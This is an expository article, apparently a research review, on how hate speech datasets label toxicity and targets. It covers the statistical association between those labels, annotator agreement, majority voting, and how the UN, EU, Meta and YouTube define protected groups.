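(Adding up the toxic texts for each target category separately gives about 3,870 instead of 3,929. The difference is too small to matter here.)

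If the labels were statistically independent, about 48% of the texts with a target would be toxic, or 3,533. The actual number is almost 400 higher. The usual measure of association for a table like this is the phi coefficient. If a and b are the toxic and non-toxic counts in the first row, and c and d are those in the second, then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is 0 when the labels are statistically independent and 1 when they always coincide. For TRuST:

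φ = (3,929 × 2,544 − 3,448 × 1,577) / √(7,377 × 4,121 × 5,506 × 5,992) ≈ 0.14

So the labels are not statistically independent in this dataset, and with more than 11,000 texts, the gap is much too large to be due to chance. But the association is weak. Guessing "toxic" for every text with a target and "not toxic" for the rest would be right about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for always guessing "not toxic".

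Knowing whether a text is toxic does not change the best guess about whether it has a target. Among toxic texts, 71% have a target, and among non-toxic texts, 58% do, so the best guess is "has a target" in both cases.

The labelling rules influenced these numbers. The students put insults to individuals under "no target", so that row contains a lot of ordinary abuse, which raises its toxic share and weakens the association. Insults to politicians were an exception, because any text that named a politician or a party went under "politics". Of the 1,281 texts there, 63% are toxic. Without those texts, phi falls to about 0.13.

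Another rule makes the association harder to interpret. Atil and colleagues told the students to take the target into account when judging toxicity, since the same words may be toxic when said about one group but not another. They also asked the students to imagine belonging to the target group. Some of the association may therefore come from the students' reaction to seeing a group discussed, and some from the texts themselves, but the counts don't show how much comes from each.

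The results differ slightly for the texts that models labelled, where about 42% of those with a target are toxic, compared with 24% of those without, and phi is about 0.17. The association is still weak, although machine labels are less trustworthy evidence because a model may treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity.

### Toxic shares for different groups

The 53% figure for texts with a target is an average over groups that differ enormously. These are some of the shares among the hand-labelled texts:

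| Target | Texts | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 723 | 75% |
| Jewish people | 474 | 67% |
| Arab people | 105 | 65% |
| Muslims | 528 | 55% |
| Women | 492 | 51% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 521 | 50% |
| White people | 278 | 46% |
| Refugees and immigrants | 188 | 41% |
| *No target* | 4,121 | 38% |
| Native Americans | 169 | 33% |
| Disabled people | 412 | 30% |
| The United States | 188 | 29% |

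In TRuST, a text that targets disabled people is less likely to be toxic than a text that targets nobody (see the rows below "no target"). The weak positive association between having a target and being toxic in the whole dataset therefore combines a strong positive association for Black people with negative ones for several other groups.

The shares in the table depend on where the texts came from and how the builders of the older datasets looked for them, so the table can't be read as a ranking of how badly people speak about each group.

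Mathew and colleagues built HateXplain, one of TRuST's five sources, by searching Twitter and the social network Gab for posts that contained words from lists of hateful and offensive terms. A search like this finds hostile posts about groups for whom the lists contain many slurs. When annotators highlighted the words that made a post hateful, the three most common were "moslems", a slur for Black people and a slur for Jews, and these appear in 30% of the hateful posts. Annotators judged 47% of the Gab posts hateful but only 8% of the tweets, so a different mix of the two would have produced a very different dataset.

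HateXplain probably contributed little to the rows for Native Americans and disabled people. Its annotators could not choose disability as a target group. They could choose Indigenous people, but that group is not among the ten communities the researchers kept, each of which had to appear in at least 100 posts.

*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by the language model GPT-3. The researchers gave the model example sentences about a group and collected the similar sentences it produced. The harmless examples came from sources such as news articles and blogs, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. The researchers deliberately produced about equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements for every group. For example, there are 10,371 toxic and 10,251 harmless statements about Native Americans, a toxic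 share of 50%. The researchers chose that balance, so it doesn't measure public opinion of Native Americans.

Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to the examples that had prompted it, assuming that toxic examples lead to toxic output. Atil and colleagues found these labels particularly unreliable and had their students label the texts again. This may explain why the shares for Native Americans and disabled people are well below 50%. Almost all the statements avoid slurs and swear words, and the students were told to call a text non-toxic if it had an easily available harmless reading. A faintly condescending sentence about disabled people could therefore count as non-toxic, though a Gab post with a slur usually could not.

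The proportion of statements about a group that are toxic can depend heavily on how a dataset was built, as the figures for Jewish people show. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' data, 50% of the statements about Jewish people are toxic, compared with 67% in TRuST. Hartvigsen and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic in *Social Bias Frames*, an older dataset of social media posts. The figures differ because the builders collected different texts and applied different standards to them, not because public attitudes to Jews changed.

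To learn how people in general speak about a group, a researcher would need a nearly random sample of what they write. Dataset builders rarely use one for training because it would contain so little hate. Sachdeva and colleagues began the MHS corpus with broad streams of public comments, including a random sample of tweets, and used two models to sort the comments into five bins, from irrelevant to extremely hateful. They then deliberately oversampled the very hateful bin, the extremely hateful bin, and a bin of comments that were relevant but not hateful.

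As a result, nearly every comment in the corpus has a target. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, combined the annotators' answers for 35,243 of the comments, counting a group as a target if at least half the annotators ticked it. They classed 9,046 comments as hate speech and found only 48 with no target. More than 26,000 comments therefore have a target but are not hate speech. In one of them, which the researchers slightly reworded, a woman says people would rather stand on the bus than sit next to her, and adds that "hijabi life is awesome". The comment concerns Muslims, but any hostility it describes comes from the other passengers.

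Almost every comment in this version of the corpus has a target, so knowing that a comment has one barely helps predict whether it is hateful. Casula and Tonelli do not report how many of the 48 are hate speech, but phi must lie between −0.06 and 0.02 whatever the number is. Hate speech must have a target by definition, yet it has practically no correlation with targets here because the builders of the corpus Casula and Tonelli used had gathered so many harmless comments about groups.

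The same thing could happen to TRuST. If Atil and colleagues had added about 2,900 harmless texts with targets, perhaps from news reports about disability or religion, the toxic share among texts with a target would have dropped to 38% and phi to zero. Adding 5,000 would have made phi negative. The existing labels would not have changed, and every example in the table of four combinations would still be valid. Whether having a target and being toxic are statistically dependent varies with the texts collected, but they are conceptually independent in any collection because of how they are defined.

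### The everyday meaning of "target"

This argument assumes the MHS definition of a target. A critic could reply that Gupta and colleagues settled the argument by choosing that definition, because the two harmless comments have no target in the ordinary, hostile sense of the word.

Researchers use the hostile sense too. In their abstract, Mathew and colleagues describe the target community as "the victim" of hateful or offensive speech. But they also had annotators select target communities in posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, which have no victim. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that datasets define targeting differently, and that some limit it to hateful content.

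The objection shows that the first premise is a choice about how to define "target", not a discovery about language. If "target" were used in the hostile sense, any post with a target would be hostile by definition, and the top-right cell of the table would no longer have an example.

The two questions would still be separate even if the first answer needed another name, such as "group concerned". Annotators could still record that the comment on hiring concerns non-white people and does not attack them.

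Having a target in the hostile sense is also different from being toxic. "You always suck" would still be toxic with no group target. A calm, polite article arguing that Sikhs should not be allowed to join the police targets Sikhs in any sense of the word, but whether it is toxic depends on the definition. It may not be rude or disrespectful enough to count under Perspective API's wording, but it would presumably count under Atil and colleagues' guidelines, which treat "Arabs should not be offered any jobs" as toxic.

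There is also a technical reason to keep harm out of the target label. In later work, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, predict toxicity judgements with a model of the form

y ~ P(y | x, a, t)

where x is the text, a is the annotator's demographic group, t is the target group and y is the annotator's verdict. The target is an input, because they expect people to judge the same words differently depending on whom the words concern. This works only if annotators can fill in t without first deciding y. If they recorded a target only for posts they had already found toxic, a blank t would give away the verdict on every harmless post, and the model could score well without learning anything about the text.

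## How the annotation question decides which posts receive a target label

Annotation instructions determine whether a harmless post can receive a target label. In some datasets, annotators name a group for every post, so a kind remark about Muslims is labeled as a post about Muslims. In others, they name a group only after judging a post hateful or offensive, so the same remark gets no target label. Still others record which identities a post mentions, and researchers later use those labels as if they were targets.

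### A target for every post

The annotators of the MHS corpus and the students who labelled TRuST for Atil and colleagues considered the target of every post before judging harm, so they could label a target without first calling the post toxic. The two judgements were not completely separate in TRuST, though, because the students also checked the targets when they judged toxicity. If a target seemed wrong, all the students labelled the text again and the majority decided, so a student could revise a target after considering whether the text was toxic.

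To build TOXIGEN, Hartvigsen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with example sentences about a group and labelled each statement it generated with that group, whether the examples were toxic or harmless. The dataset therefore has 10,463 harmless statements labelled as being about Muslims.

With this method, GPT-3 sometimes wrote about someone other than the intended group. To check, the researchers showed crowdworkers some of the statements with the intended group printed underneath. They asked, "In your opinion, does the text refer to the given targeted group?" and "In your opinion, how does the text refer to the targeted individual/group?" They also asked separate questions about harm, and workers answered both kinds of question even for harmless statements. Among 792 test statements, those meant to be about Muslims did refer to Muslims 89% to 96% of the time, depending on how the researchers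 had generated them. For Jewish people, the figure was only 60% to 67%. These figures may be slightly too high, because seeing the group's name may have made workers more likely to find a reference to it.

HateXplain is harder to classify because Mathew and colleagues describe the target inconsistently. They had three crowdworkers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal and select the target communities from a list that included "None". They call the target the victim of the speech in their abstract, but a community "mentioned in the post" in their introduction. For a normal post that names Muslims, the right answer is "None" under the first description and "Islam" under the second.

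The workers seem to have read the task both ways. One post in the HateXplain data claims that feminism has robbed women of their dignity. Two workers judged it normal, and one of them selected women as the target while the other selected "None". The third judged it offensive and selected women.

This matters for Mathew and colleagues' bias tests, which rely on the community labels of normal posts. One of their measures, Subgroup AUC, is the probability that a detector scores a random toxic post about a community higher than a random normal post about the same community. If many workers answered "None" for normal posts, the normal posts that did get a community label may be unrepresentative, with too many borderline remarks like the one about feminism.

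### A target only for hostile posts

The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) has a hierarchy in which most posts never reach the question about targets. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, collected 14,100 tweets and had crowdworkers label them on three levels. At level A, a tweet is offensive if it contains profanity or insults or threatens someone. At level B, an offensive tweet is either targeted or just general swearing. At level C, a targeted tweet is aimed at an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event. The tweets divide up like this:

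| Level A | Level B | Level C | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | – | – | 9,460 |
| Offensive | Untargeted | – | 551 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Individual | 2,507 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Group | 1,152 |
| Offensive | Targeted | Other | 430 |

At level C, 10,011 tweets have no label. One of them praises a man for being generous with his offers. It is about a person, but it has no target label because it is not offensive. The target labels are also coarser than those in the MHS corpus, because level C gives the kind of target and not its identity. A tweet that insults Muslims and a tweet about "these idiots" would both be labeled "group".

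The Gab Hate Corpus records which kind of group a post attacks, including groups defined by religion, race, gender or political identification. In *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Brendan Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2022) had at least three annotators check each of 27,665 Gab posts for "hate-based rhetoric". (A different Kennedy produced the MHS corpus.) But as Sachdeva and colleagues explain, a post has a target label only if it expresses hate towards that target.

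In *AbuseAnalyzer*, Chandra, Pathak and colleagues (2020) similarly assigned a target only to the 4,120 of 7,601 Gab posts that their annotators judged abusive. One of the harmless posts, about a Black girl learning that white parents were adopting her, therefore has no target label. The researchers' classifier wrongly marked it as abusive, probably because of the word "black". The target labels can't be used to find other harmless posts about Black people and measure how often this happens.

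Who gets to answer a question matters more than its wording, as the 2020 dataset in *Social Bias Frames*, by Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, shows. Crowdworkers read 44,671 posts and first answered "Could this post be considered offensive, disrespectful, or toxic to anyone/someone?" Only those who answered yes or maybe went on to "Does the post imply offense/disrespect to an identity-related group of people?" Those who answered yes to that question then answered "Which identity group is referred to in this post?"

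The last question could apply to any post, because people can refer to a group kindly. If the workers had answered it for every post, the labels would have been fairly similar to those in the MHS corpus. But because of the two earlier questions, the labels cover only posts that somebody thought might offend a group.

Researchers still label targets only in posts they judge toxic or hateful. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a 2026 study of hostility in discussions of AI, three annotators gave each toxic post one main target, such as AI companies, people who support AI or people who oppose it. These targets are broader than the social groups in most hate speech datasets. All other posts received "NA". Criticism of an AI company counted as toxic only if it was rude or insulting, so a measured complaint about a company received no target label. *Mapping Multiclass-Targeted Hate Speech in Online Discourse*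 (2026) presents new, target-specific labels for HatEval, a 2019 hate speech dataset. A label that combines hate with a group also can't apply to a harmless post.

Labeling targets only in hateful posts saves work, since only 29% of the tweets in OLID needed an answer at level C. It also suits moderators who only want to know whom the abuse attacks. But researchers who label target and harm separately can get the same information by looking at the targets of the hateful posts. They can also find harmless posts about a group, which isn't possible when only hateful posts have target labels.

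### Mentions in place of targets

In Civil Comments, a large collection of comments on news articles that Jigsaw released for toxicity research, annotators instead marked which identities a comment mentioned, such as genders or religions, regardless of what it said about them. Friendly and hostile comments about Muslims therefore get the same identity label, as in the MHS corpus. But a comment that merely names a group, like the notice about the museum's Roma exhibition, also gets an identity label, and a coded attack on "skypes" might not.

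These labels are easy to mistake for targets. Carvallo, Quiroga and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Social Media Comments with a Novel Named Entity Recognition System*, describe the labels in Jigsaw's data as "indicating targets of attacks". To build software that highlights the words naming the group under attack, they trained one model on another dataset, ran it on Jigsaw's comments, and kept the words it found if a second model assigned them to the same group as Jigsaw's label. A match confirms that the words and the comment concern the same group, but if the label records only a mention, the match adds no evidence of an attack on that group.

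Carvallo and colleagues then reviewed the results by hand to remove words that were not part of an attack, but the frequent words in their final data still include "homophobia", "anti-gay" and "islamophobia". They treat such words as a sign of the attacks a group may face. This is partly reasonable, but people mostly use these words to object to hostility, so many of the comments probably defend the group.

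### One supportive sentence under each scheme

Suppose someone writes: "Muslims have been the kindest neighbours we ever had." If the annotators follow their instructions and find nothing offensive in it, the sentence gets these labels:

| Dataset | When annotators record a group | Label for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MHS corpus | For every comment | Religion: Muslims |
| TRuST | For every text | Muslim |
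| TOXIGEN | The prompt fixes the group in advance | Muslim |
| HateXplain | For every post, with inconsistent descriptions | Islam or "None" |
| Civil Comments | Whenever a comment mentions one | Muslim |
| OLID | Only for targeted insults and threats | Blank |
| Gab Hate Corpus | Only for hate | Blank |
| AbuseAnalyzer | Only for abuse | Blank |
| Social Bias Frames | Only for possible offence to a group | Blank |
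| Anti-AI in the Wild | Only for toxic posts | "NA" |

(The row for TOXIGEN assumes that GPT-3 wrote the sentence after seeing examples about Muslims.)

The sentence is the same in every row, and nobody disagrees about what it means. The labels differ only because of what the annotators had to decide first. In the last five rows, "The bus was late again" would also get a blank or "NA", so the target label in those datasets cannot distinguish a compliment to Muslims from a sentence that mentions no group.

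### What a blank target label means

In the MHS corpus and TRuST, a blank or "no target" means annotators judged that the post concerns none of the listed groups. In the Gab Hate Corpus, it can mean either that the post concerns no group or that it concerns one without hate, and the target labels don't distinguish these cases. OLID is slightly better because annotators judged the 551 tweets marked "untargeted" at level B to have no target, but its other 9,460 blanks are ambiguous.

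Sachdeva and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to test a model trained on the MHS corpus on other data. The Gab Hate Corpus seemed well suited because it has 27,665 posts and similar target categories, but it labels targets only in hateful posts, while their model had learned to identify targets whether or not a comment was hateful. Suppose the model marked 100 Gab posts as concerning religion and was right every time, but only 60 of the posts were hateful. The other 40 would have no target label, so they would count as mistakes, and the model's precision would be 0.60 instead of 1.

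Sachdeva and colleagues therefore dropped every post without a target label, which left 7,801 posts, or 28% of the corpus. This was sensible, but all the remaining posts express hate towards somebody. The test therefore can't show whether the model finds the target of a friendly or neutral post, or how often it reports a target in a post that has none.

### What a detector learns from blanks

The damage is greater when a team trains a detector on such data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts about Muslims, of which 300 are hateful. If annotators record a target for every post, the detector is trained on 1,000 examples labelled "Muslims". If they record targets only for hateful posts, it is trained on 300. If the training software also treats a blank as a "no", the other 700 posts become training examples for "not Muslims", even though they are about Muslims.

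The effect is easy to write down. For a post x, let r = 1 if the post concerns a given group and h = 1 if it is hateful towards that group. A dataset that labels every post records r. A dataset that labels only hateful posts records 1 when both r and h are 1, and a detector trained on it learns the probability of that combination:

P(r = 1 and h = 1 | x) = P(r = 1 | x) × P(h = 1 | r = 1, x)

The first factor is about reference and the second is about hostility. For the sentence about kind neighbours, the first might be 0.99 and the second 0.02, so their product is about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector will not label the sentence as targeting Muslims. More data and a better model won't change this, because 0.02 is the correct probability given the training labels. The detector will also miss a post that is certainly about Muslims but has only a 40% chance of being hateful.

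Researchers can avoid this by ignoring the blanks in training instead of treating them as "no". Sap and colleagues did so. When a post had no group label because the workers had judged it harmless, their model paid no penalty for whatever group it predicted. The model then learns something different:

P(r = 1 | h = 1, x)

This is the probability that the post concerns the group, given that it is hostile (or, for Social Bias Frames, possibly offensive, which is what h = 1 means there). The harmless posts no longer train the model to make wrong predictions about the group, but they don't train it to make the right ones either. Its training data contains no friendly posts with a group label, so its prediction for the sentence about neighbours is extrapolated from hostile posts.

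Labels of this kind also make it hard to compare detectors, even when nobody has trained them on the data. The researchers behind *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave two OpenAI models their definitions and compared the models' targets with those of the human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

| Model | All 766 posts | The 112 toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.59 | 0.41 |
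| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The researchers found that GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-mini assign targets about equally well when both start from the same toxicity labels. Their target scores here differ mostly because GPT-5-mini calls more posts toxic. It found 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it called toxic were not. It scores much higher than GPT-5.4-mini on the toxic posts because it gives nearly all of them a target. It scores lower on the whole sample because it also gives a target to every harmless post it calls toxic, when the right answer is "NA".

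### How far annotators agree

If naming the group were as subjective as judging harm, separating the two questions would gain less. Researchers usually check this with Krippendorff's alpha, whose formula is:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled among the posts. Suppose two annotators decide whether each of ten posts concerns Muslims. Both say yes to three posts and no to five, and they split on two. The observed disagreement is 2/10 = 0.2. Between them they gave 8 yes answers and 12 no answers, so the chance that two answers drawn at random differ is:

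D_e = (2 × 8 × 12) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.505

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60. The annotators gave the same answer for 80% of the posts, but much of that agreement could have come from chance.

Annotators agree by chance more often when one answer is rare. Sap and colleagues' workers agreed 94% of the time both on whether a post was lewd and on whether its writer seemed to belong to the group under attack. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 for the first question and only 0.17 for the second. Workers answered yes to the second question about 5% of the time, so two people who almost always said no would have agreed on most posts without reading them.

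These are the alphas that researchers have published for targets and for harm:

| Dataset | Target | Toxicity, offensiveness or hate |
|---|---|---|
| MHS corpus | 0.60 to 0.75 | – |
| TRuST | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TOXIGEN | – | 0.64 |
| HateXplain | – | 0.46 |

The range for the MHS corpus is Sachdeva and colleagues' summary, and a few single categories fall outside it.

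TRuST gives the clearest comparison, because the same students labelled the same texts for both toxicity and target. They agreed more on the target, although that question had far more possible answers. Hakimi and colleagues' readers also agreed more on the target. In Social Bias Frames, agreement was practically the same for both.

Sap and colleagues' workers probably disagreed about targets partly because they could write in any group, and they named 1,414 different ones. One worker might write "Muslims" where another wrote "Arabs". The order of the questions may also have contributed, because a worker who found a post harmless never named a group. Some disagreements about offence could therefore have become disagreements about the target, depending on how the researchers counted them.

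The annotators in *Anti-AI in the Wild* agreed more on targets than on toxicity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 against 0.69 in the communities devoted to arguing about AI. But the paper calculates the target figure only on posts that all three annotators had called toxic. This fairly keeps disagreements about toxicity out of the figure, but it also excludes the posts they disagreed about, whose targets may be harder to name.

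Chandra and colleagues report almost identical kappas for whether a post was abusive (0.719) and for abuse and target together (0.720). Naming the target was presumably not very difficult, since they used only two categories for individuals and one for all groups.

Comparisons between datasets are rough because the posts, the answer options and the annotators all differ. People generally seem to agree somewhat more about whom a post concerns than about whether it is harmful, at least when they choose from a fixed list. But an alpha of 0.66 means there is a lot of disagreement, and someone has to turn the conflicting answers into one label.

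### What majority voting discards

Most teams decide target labels by vote. In HateXplain, a community counts as a target if at least two of the three workers selected it. In OLID, two workers labelled each tweet. They disagreed on at least one level of the labelling scheme about 40% of the time, so Zampieri and colleagues brought in a third worker and took the majority label.

A post can also end up without a target label because annotators disagree about which group it concerns. Suppose three annotators read "Send them all back to the desert", and one selects Arabs, another Muslims and the third refugees. All three believe that the writer is attacking a group, but no group has two votes, so the post has no target under HateXplain's rule.

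Majority voting can also produce a combination of labels that few workers chose. Two of the three workers labeled the HateXplain post about feminism "normal", and two chose women as its target, so by majority it is a normal post that targets women. Only one worker gave both answers. Mathew and colleagues excluded a post from their analysis when all three workers chose different classes. They excluded 919 of their 20,148 posts for this reason, which must include many of the hardest cases.

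How often a minority reading survives is simple to calculate. If a share p of all readers think that a post targets Muslims, and three annotators answer independently, the chance that at least two of them select Muslims is:

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.3, this is about 0.22. So when 30% of readers hold a view, the label omits it for roughly four posts in five. For the rest, it becomes the official label, as though most readers shared it.

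Sometimes the outvoted annotators know more than the majority, and discarding their labels then does more harm than discarding careless ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues mention a machine-written statement that thanks "MGTOW", an online movement hostile to women, for its support. The annotators judged it non-toxic, probably because they had not heard of the movement. Two annotators who had not heard of it would have outvoted one who had.

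The make-up of the workforce matters for the same reason. Of the workers who labelled Social Bias Frames, 82% were white and 4% were Black. If three people from such a pool label each post, and all workers label about the same number of posts, Black workers will be the majority on about one post in 200, so a reading that only they tend to notice would almost never become the majority label.

The soft labels that Sachdeva and colleagues used in training avoid part of this loss. The post about the desert would get 0.33 for each group instead of no label. Scoring against majority votes brings the loss back, because at a threshold of 0.5, a correct prediction of 0.33 for Arabs, Muslims and refugees counts as finding no target, which matches the majority vote.

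## Which groups are allowed to count as targets

Annotators can usually select only the groups on their form, so someone has to decide which groups to list before labelling starts. Researchers often borrow the list from anti-discrimination law or a social media platform's rules. The attributes on these lists, such as race or religion, are called protected characteristics. Lawmakers and platforms wrote the lists to set out whom they would protect, so they can leave out groups that people regularly attack.

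### Laws and platform rules

The United Nations has an unusually open list. Its Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech lists seven characteristics, including colour and descent, and then adds "or other identity factor". This wording allows someone to argue that homeless people count because homelessness is an identity factor. The UN can leave its definition this vague because it carries no criminal penalties.

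Criminal law has to define the groups more precisely. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups "defined by reference to race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin". The maximum sentence must be at least one to three years in prison. Only the listed characteristics count under the decision, which omits gender, sexual orientation and disability because the Council was legislating against racism and xenophobia, not hate speech in general. The decision guarantees cover for religion only where hostility to a religion is a pretext for attacking people of a particular race or origin. States may add other criteria, and the Council mentions social status and political convictions as possible additions to the offences of denying or trivialising genocide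 and war crimes.

Platforms also write closed lists, but theirs are longer. YouTube says it based its list on existing laws and advice from experts in areas such as civil rights. The current list, in YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, includes military veterans and the victims of major violent events. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, includes neither group but does include people with a serious disease.

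| Characteristic | United Nations | Council of the European Union | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour, descent | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Nationality or national origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caste | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Sex or gender | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Gender identity | – | – | Yes | Not separately |
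| Sexual orientation | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Serious disease | – | – | Yes | – |
| Age | – | – | Only with another characteristic | Yes |
| Immigration status | – | – | Only against the worst attacks | Yes |
| Veterans, victims of violent events | – | – | – | Yes |
| Occupation | – | – | Only with another characteristic | – |
| Political affiliation | – | – | – | – |
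| **Type of list** | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |

(A dash means that the list does not include the characteristic by name. The UN's list could still cover it.)

Meta's list of protected characteristics is slightly more flexible than it looks, because the company sometimes treats a word as a stand-in for one of them, depending on how people use that word locally.

The lists also differ on mistaken identity, as when somebody attacks a Sikh they take to be a Muslim. YouTube bans posts in which someone shouts at a person that a protected group are "pests", whether or not that person belongs to the group. The EU offence concerns hatred against a group "or a member of such a group". It covers the Sikh less clearly, because the Sikh is not a Muslim, although a prosecutor could argue that the speaker was inciting hatred of Muslims in general.

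### Changes since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct" and narrowed the range of attacks it bans. The list of protected characteristics, which includes gender identity, stayed the same. The policy no longer mentions describing women as household objects, calling transgender people "it" or blaming a protected group for the coronavirus. It now allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, objected the same day, saying that Meta had weakened its safeguards for women, immigrants, people of colour and LGBTQ people.

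YouTube changed its own list of protected groups. Google's *Transparency Report* used to list gender identity separately from sex and gender. By April 2025, YouTube had removed the words "gender identity and expression" from its hate speech policy, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025). It had also removed an example of hate speech that described a protected group's status as a mental illness in need of a cure. A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that the changes were routine copy edits and that the hate speech policies had not changed.

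If that is right, YouTube's moderators still treat an attack on transgender people as an attack based on gender. But the current list doesn't include that interpretation, so if a researcher copies the list into an annotation guideline, some annotators will read "gender" as including transgender people and others will not.

Platforms add groups to their lists as well as remove them. In its *FAQs* about an earlier update, YouTube announced that it was adding caste and the victims of major violent events. A dataset built on a platform's rules therefore reflects those rules on a particular date, which researchers should record.

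### Can men and white people be targets?

Meta and YouTube list characteristics, such as race and gender, instead of particular groups. Everybody has a race and a gender, so men and white people can count as targets just as women and Black people can. The MHS form also has boxes for men, white people and heterosexual people. Some scholars think hate speech rules should not treat these groups alike.

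The legal scholar Mari Matsuda argued in 1989 that the law should restrict racist speech only if it met three conditions: it conveyed a message of racial inferiority, it was directed against a historically oppressed group, and it was persecutory, hateful and degrading. On this view, the particular harm of racist speech is that it helps keep a group subordinate. An insult to white Americans may hurt, but it isn't backed by such a hierarchy, and the people it hurts can more easily retreat to places where nobody shares the contempt. The political scientist Katharine Gelber made a related argument in 2019, treating hate speech as an act of discrimination that works only against people who already face systemic discrimination. By her account, the same sentence can be hate speech when aimed at one group but not when aimed at another.

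Deciding which groups are oppressed is difficult because the answer depends on the place and the time. Christians are a large majority in Brazil but a vulnerable minority in Pakistan. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a violent tweet from 2022 that called Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, a cockroach and abused Tutsi. Hutu extremists murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in 1994, but Kagame is Tutsi and has held power for decades. It is hard to say whether Tutsi in Rwanda were systemically oppressed in 2022, yet hardly anyone would want a hate speech rule that didn't cover this tweet.

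Matsuda and Gelber can reasonably reply that the context should be considered. Matsuda's condition concerns historical oppression, so it would cover the Tutsi, and courts regularly judge whether groups are disadvantaged. But courts have evidence and months to consider it, while an annotator often has a single comment, perhaps half a minute to judge it, and no information about which country it came from.

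The main argument for symmetrical rules is that they protect each person equally and spare moderators from ranking groups by how much they have suffered. The rules also keep working when a group's position in society changes. Defenders of these rules would add that it is wrong to despise people for their race, whatever that race's position.

But applying the same rule to every protected group can give silly results. Facebook (2018) discussed at a policy meeting whether to treat gender differently from other protected characteristics, with "boys are gross" as an example. Applied literally, the same rule would treat that sentence like "Jews are gross", because both express disgust at a protected group. Moderators might also remove posts by women complaining about how men treat them. Meta now makes a small exception for gender by allowing some cursing at men or women after a romantic break-up.

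Supporters of symmetry can answer that a group can count as a target without suffering serious harm. Moderators could label boys as the target of "boys are gross" and still decide that the sentence is trivial. For target labels, this answer seems decisive, because a researcher who agrees with Matsuda can ignore the comments about white people in a dataset with a symmetrical list, while one who disagrees with her cannot recover labels that nobody recorded. If TRuST's form had left white people out, for example, nobody could have calculated how many of the texts about them were toxic. The argument about power matters a great deal for judging harm and deciding what platforms should remove, but it is a poor reason to leave a group off the form.

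Annotators may still apply their own view of power without being asked. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) includes among its borderline cases a post that reads "hate white people". The post's dataset labels it non-hateful, but a language model called it hateful because it expresses hatred of a racial group. The annotators may have believed that white people can't be the targets of hate speech, or they may have read the fragment as a description of somebody else's attitude, and the label doesn't show which.

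### Political parties and occupations

The UN, the EU, Meta and YouTube do not name political affiliation in their lists of protected characteristics. One justification for leaving it out is that parties compete for power and voters must be free to attack them, though this justifies harsh criticism of a party more easily than calling its voters vermin. A common justification, that people choose their politics, is weaker because people can also choose their religion, which is on all four lists.

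Researchers are more willing than platforms to count political groups as targets. The MHS form, the Gab Hate Corpus and TRuST all have a category for politics, so "Republicans are vermin" has a target in all three, though it would not violate either platform's hate speech rules.

Occupations get even less attention. Meta gives them "some protections", but only when a post also refers to a protected characteristic. YouTube does not list occupation, though it does protect veterans, a group defined by a former job. HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues' set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, includes abuse of professions as an example of what a detector should not flag as hate speech.

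### Immigrants, castes and countries

On Facebook, Meta divides attacks into two tiers and protects immigrants only from the first, which includes comparisons to insects and claims that a group are murderers. Most insults are in the second tier, so a user may write "immigrants are stupid" but not "Mexicans are stupid". Someone who wants to insult Mexicans can therefore call them immigrants. YouTube treats immigration status like any other protected characteristic. The EU's list does not mention immigrants, who come from many countries and so do not share a national origin.

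Attacks on immigrants are also hard to separate from arguments about immigration. Hu and Lee cite a post demanding that immigration be cut by at least 75%. The dataset labels it hateful, but a language model classified it as a political opinion. Meta allows criticism of immigration policy, so it would presumably leave the post up. Whether the post has a target depends on the guideline. Hakimi and colleagues' first question covered immigration policy as well as immigrants, so their readers would have answered yes. An MHS annotator could reasonably decide that the post is about a policy and tick nothing.

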